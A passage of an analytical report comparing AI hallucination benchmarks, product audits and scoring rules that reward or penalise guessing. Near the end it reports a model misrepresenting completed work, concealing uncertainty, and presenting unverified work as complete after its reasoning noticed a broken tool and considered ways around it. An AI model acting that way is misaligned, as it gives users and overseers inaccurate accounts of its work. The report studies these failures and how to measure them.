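|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 1 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | 31% |
| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | 22% |
| April 24, 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | 22% |
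| August 18, 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | Claude Fable 5, 43 | 22% |
| September 5, 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | 21% or less |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | 12% |

The highest accuracy has risen unevenly. Gemini 3 Pro came out within days of the test's launch, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points. The record then hardly changed until April 2026, and rose another eight points by August. The slope of a straight line fitted to these figures depends on whether the line starts just before or just after Gemini 3 Pro.

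Changes of grader also affect the early rows. Between November and March, Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41% and Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16, though neither model's name changed. A new grader is a likely cause. The original paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Artificial Analysis (2026) was using Gemini 3 Flash until August 6, when it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. It described the effect of the August switch as small, with most models moving by less than a point on its overall index of model ability, but Omniscience is only one of many tests in that index. Differences of two or three points across these dates are too small to interpret.

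The larger break came with version 1.1 in October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new edition has 3,000 questions. The company removed easy questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Rescoring old answers on the questions the two versions share would therefore allow only a partial comparison. Most models have lower net scores on version 1.1, so the 12-point gap in accuracy between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 probably understates the improvement.

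With 6,000 questions, the margin of error on a net score near 44 is about two points, so GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September could easily have been chance. But Astra gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1. Jackson and colleagues list the three highest accuracies at that date as 67%, 66% and 65%, all from Fable models. Astra's accuracy was therefore at most 65%, so with a net score of 44 it gave at most 21 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 24 for Fable 5.1. That is also a large improvement on GPT-5.5, which gave 37.

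Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and got slightly more right and slightly more wrong. The August leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues gives Fable 5 an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong, leaving its net score at 43. Rounding could shift these figures by a point or so, but Anthropic found the same pattern in its own closed-book tests of the closely related Mythos models, where Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and was both right and wrong more often. The leaderboard lists Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", so that older model probably gave some of the answers.

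The models with the lowest hallucination rates on the leaderboard are often ones that few people would choose for factual work. MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests a very small model, had the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' August edition, at 1%, and still ranked first in September. A model can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it knows very little. Missing data can also produce a low figure. The March edition lists Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the original paper reported 48%, and the full table of rates omits the model. The 0% is almost certainly a missing value that the website displayed as zero.

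### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's latest models behave in nearly the opposite way to Fable 5.2. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4% at medium reasoning effort, the lowest of any model. The rate for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, also rounds to 4% at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains over earlier Google models partly to fewer hallucinations.

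Press reports on Carbon seem to conflict. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called it the least likely to hallucinate, while Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported a higher hallucination rate than Argon's. The reasoning setting probably explains the difference, since Franzen was writing about results at high effort and Carbon's 4% is for medium effort.

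The low rate alone does not show how many errors Carbon makes, because that also depends on its accuracy. No exact figure for its accuracy is to hand, but the published results put limits on it. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes the rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which gives a lower limit. (Voss writes for a minor news site, so this limit is less certain than the other.) The upper limit comes from the net scores. The three highest on the leaderboard are 67, 65 and 64, all for Fable 5.2, so Carbon's can be no more than 64. With hallucination rate H,

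accuracy = (net score / 100 + H) / (1 + H)

A net score of 64 and a rate of 4.2% give an accuracy of (0.64 + 0.042) / 1.042, or about 65%. Carbon's other measures follow from these two limits.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 45–65% |
| Wrong-answer share | 12% | 1.5–2.3% |
| Abstained or partial | 9% | 33–53% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
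| Wrong share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 2–5% |
| Net score | 67 | 43–64 |

Even at the least favourable end of the range, Carbon gives about a fifth as many wrong answers as Fable. It also leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer, while Fable leaves fewer than a tenth. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k, Fable scores 79 − 12k per hundred questions. Carbon scores higher than Fable when k is above about 1.3 if Carbon's accuracy is 65%, or about 3.5 if it is 45%. At k = 9, Fable scores −29 and Carbon scores between 24 and 52.

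Fable's extra answers are probably worth having for drafting work where someone will look up each fact anyway. Carbon is the safer choice for a tool that gives facts to people who won't check them, provided that they are sent to a reliable source when they get a "don't know". Neither error rate applies directly to everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis chose these questions to be hard.

Generally weak knowledge does not explain Carbon's lead on hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon first on Omniscience at high effort when the model came out on October 28, before Fable 5.2 appeared.

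### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models have learned to guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's accompanying post on why language models hallucinate gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guessed would get about three right and state about 997 falsehoods, and it would rank above a model that admitted ignorance every time.

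OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. If developers select and tune models for high scores on tests that reward guessing, they will tend to end up with models that guess.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and subtract t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while an abstention still scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. This is the penalty rule Wei and colleagues described, with the penalty calculated from the required confidence.

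| Confidence required, t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

An institution can use the same rule in its own tests. If an error in a client letter does as much harm as nine useful answers do good, it should set t at 90%, state that threshold in the prompt and deduct 9 points for each wrong answer. The rule does not improve a model's ability to judge its own confidence, but an overconfident model will still answer too often and lose points, which makes the problem visible.

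Some graders have acted on the argument. Omniscience has penalised wrong answers from the start, and Jackson and colleagues said they created it partly because of the incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis also included the test in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking of models. VentureBeat reported that this version dropped three tests that AI companies often cite in their marketing. In June 2026, Omniscience accuracy made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current weights are 10% and 5%.

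This is still a small part of the ranking. OpenAI argues that the main accuracy tests need new scoring, and that adding a few tests that reward caution is not enough. The scoring of the main tests has changed little. In the index's version of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the model has to state its confidence, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right.

The index can also reward a model for abstaining when it could have answered correctly, because it uses the hallucination rate instead of the wrong-answer share. A model with Fable 5.2's results, 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions out of 100, earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in all. If it answered one of the nine correctly, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly) to 60% (12 of 20). It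 would then earn 8.0 and 2.0 points, and its total would fall slightly to 10.0. Net scores and the threshold rule do not have this problem.

OpenAI published its argument in September 2025, and GPT-5.1, released two months later, abstained far more than GPT-5. The next three OpenAI models in the table again answered nearly every question. Some of that reversal may be due to the higher reasoning settings used to test them, since GPT-5.2 still abstained or gave a partial answer on about 25% of questions at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors, which may mean that it abstains more or that it knows more.

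Google's models changed most. Gemini 3 Pro abstained or gave partial answers on 4% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22%, and Gemini 4 Carbon on at least a third. The increase began after Omniscience had started to draw attention to Google's high hallucination rates, but the timing does not prove that the test caused it. Anthropic has moved the other way. When Omniscience launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was among the highest. Thirteen months later, Google has the lowest rate, and Anthropic's best model gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not answer correctly.

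## Long answers, supplied documents and web search

At work, people usually want more than a one-line answer, and they often give the model documents or let it search the web. Published error rates for this kind of use vary enormously. For gpt-5-thinking, they range from 0.7% of claims on one test to 87.3% on another, mainly because the tests differ in how obscure the subjects are and how strictly graders check each claim against a source.

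### Prompts from ChatGPT users

The test closest to ordinary use is one OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company ran four models, with browsing turned on, on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a grading model with web access checked the answers. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | False claims per response |
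|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o averaged one false claim per response, while gpt-5-thinking averaged about one every three responses. The newer model also made slightly more correct claims per response, so it didn't make fewer false claims simply by saying less.

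However, going from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking changes the type of model as well as the release. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI treats the fast gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor and gpt-5-thinking as o3's. Moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main reduced false claims by 26% and responses with a major error by 44%. Moving from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reduced them by 65% and 78%. Switching from GPT-4o to o3 would have brought almost no improvement, so a model that reasons before answering is not automatically more factual.

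The *GPT‑5.2* card, published in December, again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, but it restated the figures for GPT-5, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined into one trend. OpenAI's launch announcement reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. AIGazine described a fall of 30 to 40% as one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 line. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on this test, and the share of responses with a major error was only 21% lower than with GPT-5.

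For later releases, OpenAI mostly reported its progress as relative reductions in errors, often on prompts that users had flagged for errors. The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant come from Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, which repeats OpenAI's announcement.

| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Ordinary ChatGPT use | 30% fewer responses with an error |
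| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | User-flagged | Claims 33% less likely to be false |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes medical, legal and financial | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer false claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | "Slightly fewer" errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Roughly 60% lower error rates on each |
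| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% lower error rates |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy and user-flagged | Roughly 30% lower error rates |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | "Substantially fewer" errors |

Relative reductions can be multiplied together, but they don't give an error rate. On high-stakes prompts, a cut of 52.5% followed by one of 60% leaves 0.475 × 0.40, or 19%, of the original errors, assuming the prompts and grader stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol would then get about 4% of such claims wrong if GPT-5.3 Instant got 20% wrong, or about 1% if GPT-5.3 Instant got 5% wrong. Someone deciding how much to check needs to know which is closer. OpenAI's own measurements on these prompts wouldn't give the error rate for everyday work, because OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult.

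Part of the August gain probably also came from a change in model type. That month, Sol, the flagship of its family, replaced the fast GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT for paying users. In July, OpenAI had found only a small difference between Sol and the standard GPT-5.5 on flagged prompts, and noted that larger models tend to be more factual. Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in Sol's family, gained only half as much as Sol on two of the three sets.

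For the July card, OpenAI also replayed past conversations with Sol, as it does to forecast breaches of its content rules, and had another model look for signs of misbehaviour in Sol's reasoning. Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often. It seems to have fabricated facts more often, but OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low and the grader for that category as imprecise. Because the grader judged Sol's reasoning, honest mistakes would mostly not count.

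### Familiar subjects

LongFact and FActScore are older tests of long answers. LongFact covers detailed accounts of concepts or of objects, such as particular people and places, and FActScore covers biographies. The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong when OpenAI ran the tests with browsing off and with browsing on.

| Model | Concepts, off / on | Objects, off / on | Biographies, off / on |
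|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 / – | 1.1 / – | 5.6 / – |
| o3 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.9 / 5.1 | 24.2 / 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 / 3.1 | 9.6 / 4.1 | 37.7 / 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 1.9 | 7.8 / 2.1 |

Browsing reduced errors most on biographies, where the models made the most errors without it. It cut o4-mini's error rate there from more than a third of claims to about 5%. On general concepts, error rates were already low without browsing, and o4-mini's rose slightly with it.

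LongFact is now too easy to predict much about how a model will do on harder work. Without browsing, GPT-4o's error rate on LongFact was slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's, but on ChatGPT prompts it was nearly three times as high. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that tests like this use topics that the web covers extensively, and they built a test on subjects where information is scarcer.

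### HalluHard

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of synchronising computers. After each answer, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must support its factual claims with in-text citations.

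For the first three subjects, a grader built on GPT-5-mini identifies cited claims and searches for evidence in up to five rounds. It can open whole web pages and PDFs, whereas an earlier grader designed for LongFact used only the snippets in search results. It then checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim, and counts a failure on either check as a hallucination. In one example, the second check caught a model that cited the real SimpleQA paper but said the test covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper says that its answers should not change over time.

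Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the grader marks a whole response as wrong if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The programming rates are therefore per response, while the other rates are per claim, and the published average mixes the two.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they used all 200 conversations, which gave 600 responses. The table shows some of their February 2026 results, in percentages, with search off and on.

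| Model | Legal, off / on | Research, off / on | Medical, off / on | Programming, off / on | Average, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.9 / – | 87.3 / – | 83.8 / – | 41.2 / – | 64.8 / – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 / – | 84.1 / – | 85.9 / – | 31.7 / – | 61.9 / – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 / 35.6 | 75.3 / 52.6 | 74.0 / 48.8 | 32.2 / 15.8 | 53.8 / 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 / 33.0 | 84.0 / 29.6 | 85.6 / 29.2 | 25.7 / 29.0 | 60.0 / 30.2 |

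All of these models have since been superseded, so the gap between this test and the others is more useful than the exact rates. AIGazine gives GPT-5.2 Thinking an error rate of 0.8% per claim on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, while the model's average on HalluHard with search is 38.2%. HalluHard covers harder subjects and counts a true statement as an error if the cited source doesn't contain it. Without search, the model also has to produce references from memory, which few careful users would ask it to do. A law firm or hospital that wants a source for every statement should expect an error rate closer to the HalluHard results with search than to the ChatGPT figure.

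To test the grader, two people checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers, which took about ten hours. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references, but on only 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgements. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

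Fan and colleagues also found that error rates rose in later turns of conversations that required citations, and that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. A user who finds a bad reference may do better to start a new conversation. In programming conversations, the error rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

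More reasoning reduced errors unevenly. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. The number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, and longer answers with more references give a model more chances to make errors.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has often seen enough about an obscure subject to encourage a guess, but too little to get it right. An institution that tests a model only with made-up names will therefore probably overestimate its reliability.

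### When search lowers the error rate

Search works best on short questions whose answers appear plainly on the web. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA with search and 55% without it. The score with search is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of the questions are flawed.

The benefit of browsing is also large on ChatGPT prompts. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* gives error rates for three models without browsing, and AIGazine gives rates for the same models, almost certainly with browsing on. If both sets of figures measure the same thing, browsing cut errors by 57% for GPT-5 Thinking, 31% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

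HalluHard gives the most detailed comparison, because the same models answered the same kinds of question with and without search. Search cut Opus 4.5's error rate by about two thirds on research and medical questions, and GPT-5.2's by about a third. It also halved GPT-5.2's rate in programming. The rate rose in two cases, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus in programming. Neither increase is good evidence that search did harm, because both are within the margin of error for the difference, which is at least 3.4 points with about 1,500 legal claims per test and about 5 points with 600 programming responses.

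The research results show which errors search removes.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, both models nearly always cited a real source, but GPT-5.2's sources did not support about half of its claims. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model can then write as if it had read a paper when it has seen only the title and a summary.

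The choice of sources probably explains part of Opus's advantage. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited far more encyclopaedia-type pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. A model can more easily support a claim with an encyclopaedia entry that it can read in full. A specialist might still prefer the paper, so a lower error rate can come with less useful sources.

### Answers from supplied documents

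A model given the right document doesn't have to find a source, but it can still misread it. Google's FACTS benchmark scores models separately on finding sources, reading supplied documents, recalling facts from memory and reading images. The overall score is the simple average of the four. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the following scores from the benchmark's launch in December 2025.

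| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Web search | Images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

The models' scores differed far more when they answered from memory than when they could search the web. Gemini led Claude by almost 46 points on memory and by fewer than 11 on web search. Closed-book rankings are therefore less relevant to an organisation that always lets the model search. However, the two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's memory and search scores doesn't isolate the effect of search.

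A model's accuracy score falls when it declines to answer as well as when it answers wrongly, so Hacks/Hackers goes too far in taking the top overall score to mean that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Claude models of that period often declined to answer on Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test, so Opus may have declined to answer many of the memory questions it missed.

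None of the three models reached 50% on images, the weakest part for both Gemini and GPT-5. Even a model that does well with text needs separate tests on scanned forms, charts and photographs.

Since 2023, the company Vectara has run a leaderboard that tests a narrower skill. Each model summarises supplied documents, and Vectara measures how often the summaries contain claims the documents don't support. GPT-5's rate was 1.4% in August 2025, on the older version of the test. Vectara has since switched to a larger, harder set of documents, meant to be closer to complex business use, so the old figure doesn't show how a current model ranks.

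The original leaderboard relies on HHEM, a model that Vectara trained to detect unsupported statements. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers acknowledge that current detectors have limitations and introduce another grader, FaithJudge, a language model that draws on varied examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. They use it to grade summaries, answers to questions and text written from tables of data.

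The wider range matters because unsupported statements are unusually easy to avoid in a summary. The model has the whole document, so it can stay close to the original wording and skip anything difficult. A summary of a lease that leaves out the break clause contains no unsupported statement, but it could cost a tenant a lot of money. A summary test also has no questions that the document cannot answer, which are the ones a model is more likely to answer from memory. The test doesn't include conflicting documents, out-of-date versions or false statements in the source that the model ought to notice.

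Legal work often involves all of these, and one invented authority can spoil an otherwise good memo. The legal test Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 therefore gives no credit to any work containing a material hallucination. A memo with 99 sound claims and one material invention would score 99% on a test that counts claims, but zero under this rule. If a model would otherwise earn 80% of the available credit, and 30% of its work contains a material hallucination, with good and bad work equally affected, its score is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. Halving that 30% would raise the score to 68%. The rule suits work that a client will use as it stands, but it is too harsh for a first draft if a lawyer will check every authority anyway.

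### How a search can fail

When a model without search makes an error, it is usually because it doesn't know something. A model with search can also make errors because it found a poor source, misread a good one, or answered from memory after the search failed. Errors from poor sources are hard for an automatic grader to catch, because a grader that searches the web may find plenty of support for a false claim that is widespread there.

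Suppose that a search finds a sound source for a share r of the questions, and that the model misreads such a source with probability m. When the search fails, let u be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer without mentioning the failure. Then

wrong-answer share = r × m + (1 − r) × u

Suppose the search succeeds for 95% of questions, and the model answers wrongly 2% of the time when it succeeds and 40% of the time when it fails. The model then gets 3.9% of all questions wrong, with 1.9% coming from successful searches and 2.0% from failed ones. More than half of the errors therefore come from the 5% of questions where the search failed. Cutting the error rate after failed searches from 40% to 4% would lower the total to 2.1%. During a partial outage, when only half of searches succeed, the same cut would lower the total from 21% to 3%.

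The GPT-6 Astra card describes a "broken search tool" test, in which OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. OpenAI found that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The company ran the test without the standing instructions its products use to prevent this kind of deception, so ChatGPT users should see fewer such failures from either model.

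The test measures only whether a model discloses that it couldn't search, so a correct answer can fail and a false one can pass. Disclosure is still valuable because readers then know which answers to check.

A model may detect that a tool has failed and still not report it to the user. In the July card, OpenAI describes cases with unreliable tools in which Sol's reasoning identified the failure but often treated it as temporary or considered ways around it. The final response could then present unverified work as complete. A list of links under the response doesn't prove that the model opened them. The software's log of searches and opened pages is better evidence, and an organisation can compare it with the sources the answer cites.

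## Outside checks of the products people use

Laboratory tests usually run a named model at a chosen setting. Most people use a product, such as the free version of ChatGPT or the summary above Google's search results, and the company behind it decides which model answers and when it searches the web. Several outside organisations have audited these products repeatedly. The audit results often look worse than the developers' own, and don't always improve from one round to the next.

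### News questions

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current news stories, and its journalists graded the answers. It then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four products 30 shared questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and in each prompt the broadcaster asked the assistant to use its own reporting where possible.

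A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which product had written them. They judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added a viewpoint not in the source. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Product | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
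| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. The four products ranged from 18% to 22% on accuracy. Gemini did so badly overall because it often gave no usable source.

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its answers allow a comparison over time.

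| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Fact and opinion confused | 12% | 3% |

The 14-point fall in the first row is larger than its margin of error of about 8 points, but the 6-point fall for accuracy is within its margin of about 7. The rounds also differed in two ways that could distort the comparison. The BBC used paid versions of three of the products in the first round and free versions in the second, which could hide an improvement. In the second round the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which could exaggerate an improvement. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

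Tech.co's *Study* (2025), an article on the first round, reports that a fifth of answers contained clear factual errors. The second round's figure is also 20%, but it covers 22 broadcasters and uses a different definition, so the match doesn't show that the error rate stayed the same.

No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026, when the answers it was based on were more than a year old.

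### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run a longer series of tests. In each round it picks false claims that are spreading online, usually ten, and tests every chatbot on them with three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, one written as if the claim were true, and one written as if by someone who wants help spreading it. The August figures below come from NewsGuard (2025), the June figures from a monthly audit, also by NewsGuard (2025), and the January figure from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

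| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | Over 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots' rate of false claims had almost doubled in a year. But the chatbots also debunked more claims, because they no longer declined to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to AI companies' decisions to give the chatbots web access and to adjust them to respond to more prompts. Both decisions improved some answers and made others worse.

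Whether the chatbots improved that year depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. The net score, debunked claims minus repeated ones, fell only slightly, from 33 to 30. If chatbots earn one point for debunking a falsehood and lose k points for repeating one, their score changed by 14 − 17k over the year. The later chatbots therefore score worse whenever k is above about 0.8, as it will be for most institutions.

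The tested claims change from round to round, which can affect the fail rate more than any change in the chatbots. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a fail rate of 24% on claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. A month later the fail rate was 40%. The chatbots are unlikely to have worsened that much in a month, and NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) links the high rate to major breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran. The later fall from 35% to about 28% is roughly the size of the margin of error, and NewsGuard had also added an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek.

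Results for single products are even less precise. In August 2025, Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%, according to Desmarais (2025). The Decoder gives 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini, and reports that Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Each chatbot gave only 30 answers, to three prompts on each of ten claims, so Claude repeated a false claim in three answers and Gemini in five. That is enough to distinguish Claude from Pi, but not to show that Claude repeats false claims less often than Gemini.

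Fail rates also vary widely by language. In NewsGuard's seven-language audit, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*) found rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese.

### The same questions every day

Asking each question once can't show whether a chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow, so Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has built its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark around repeated questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a design in which staff put the same questions to leading models every day and grade the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

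The first results came out in October 2026, after ten weeks of daily questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff hand-graded repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The most common problems were that chatbots presented old information as current and applied rules for one part of the UK to all four nations. Clear failures of consistency were rarer. Full Fact found a handful, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

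Rare failures of this kind are hard to find with a single test. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, at random, a one-day test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Asking on five days gives a 41% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, and raising that chance to 90% takes 22 days. Someone who asks once and acts on the reply has a 10% chance of acting on a wrong answer, even if a published audit recorded the chatbot's answer as correct.

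Other British tests found similar faults. ODI, a data institute, tested models on questions about government services and reported that their answers were highly inconsistent. Which?, a consumer group, found that Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, although the allowance, a limit on tax-free saving, is £20,000.

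AI developers have also started to measure consistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), so even it sometimes gets easy questions wrong.

Publishing a correction doesn't always fix a chatbot's answer. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing fact checks on them, and several gave misinformation both times.

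### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's Gemini writes above the search results. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions through Google Search in October 2025, when Overviews used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched them to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. The later score is close to the 95% that gpt-5-thinking scored on the same test with search.

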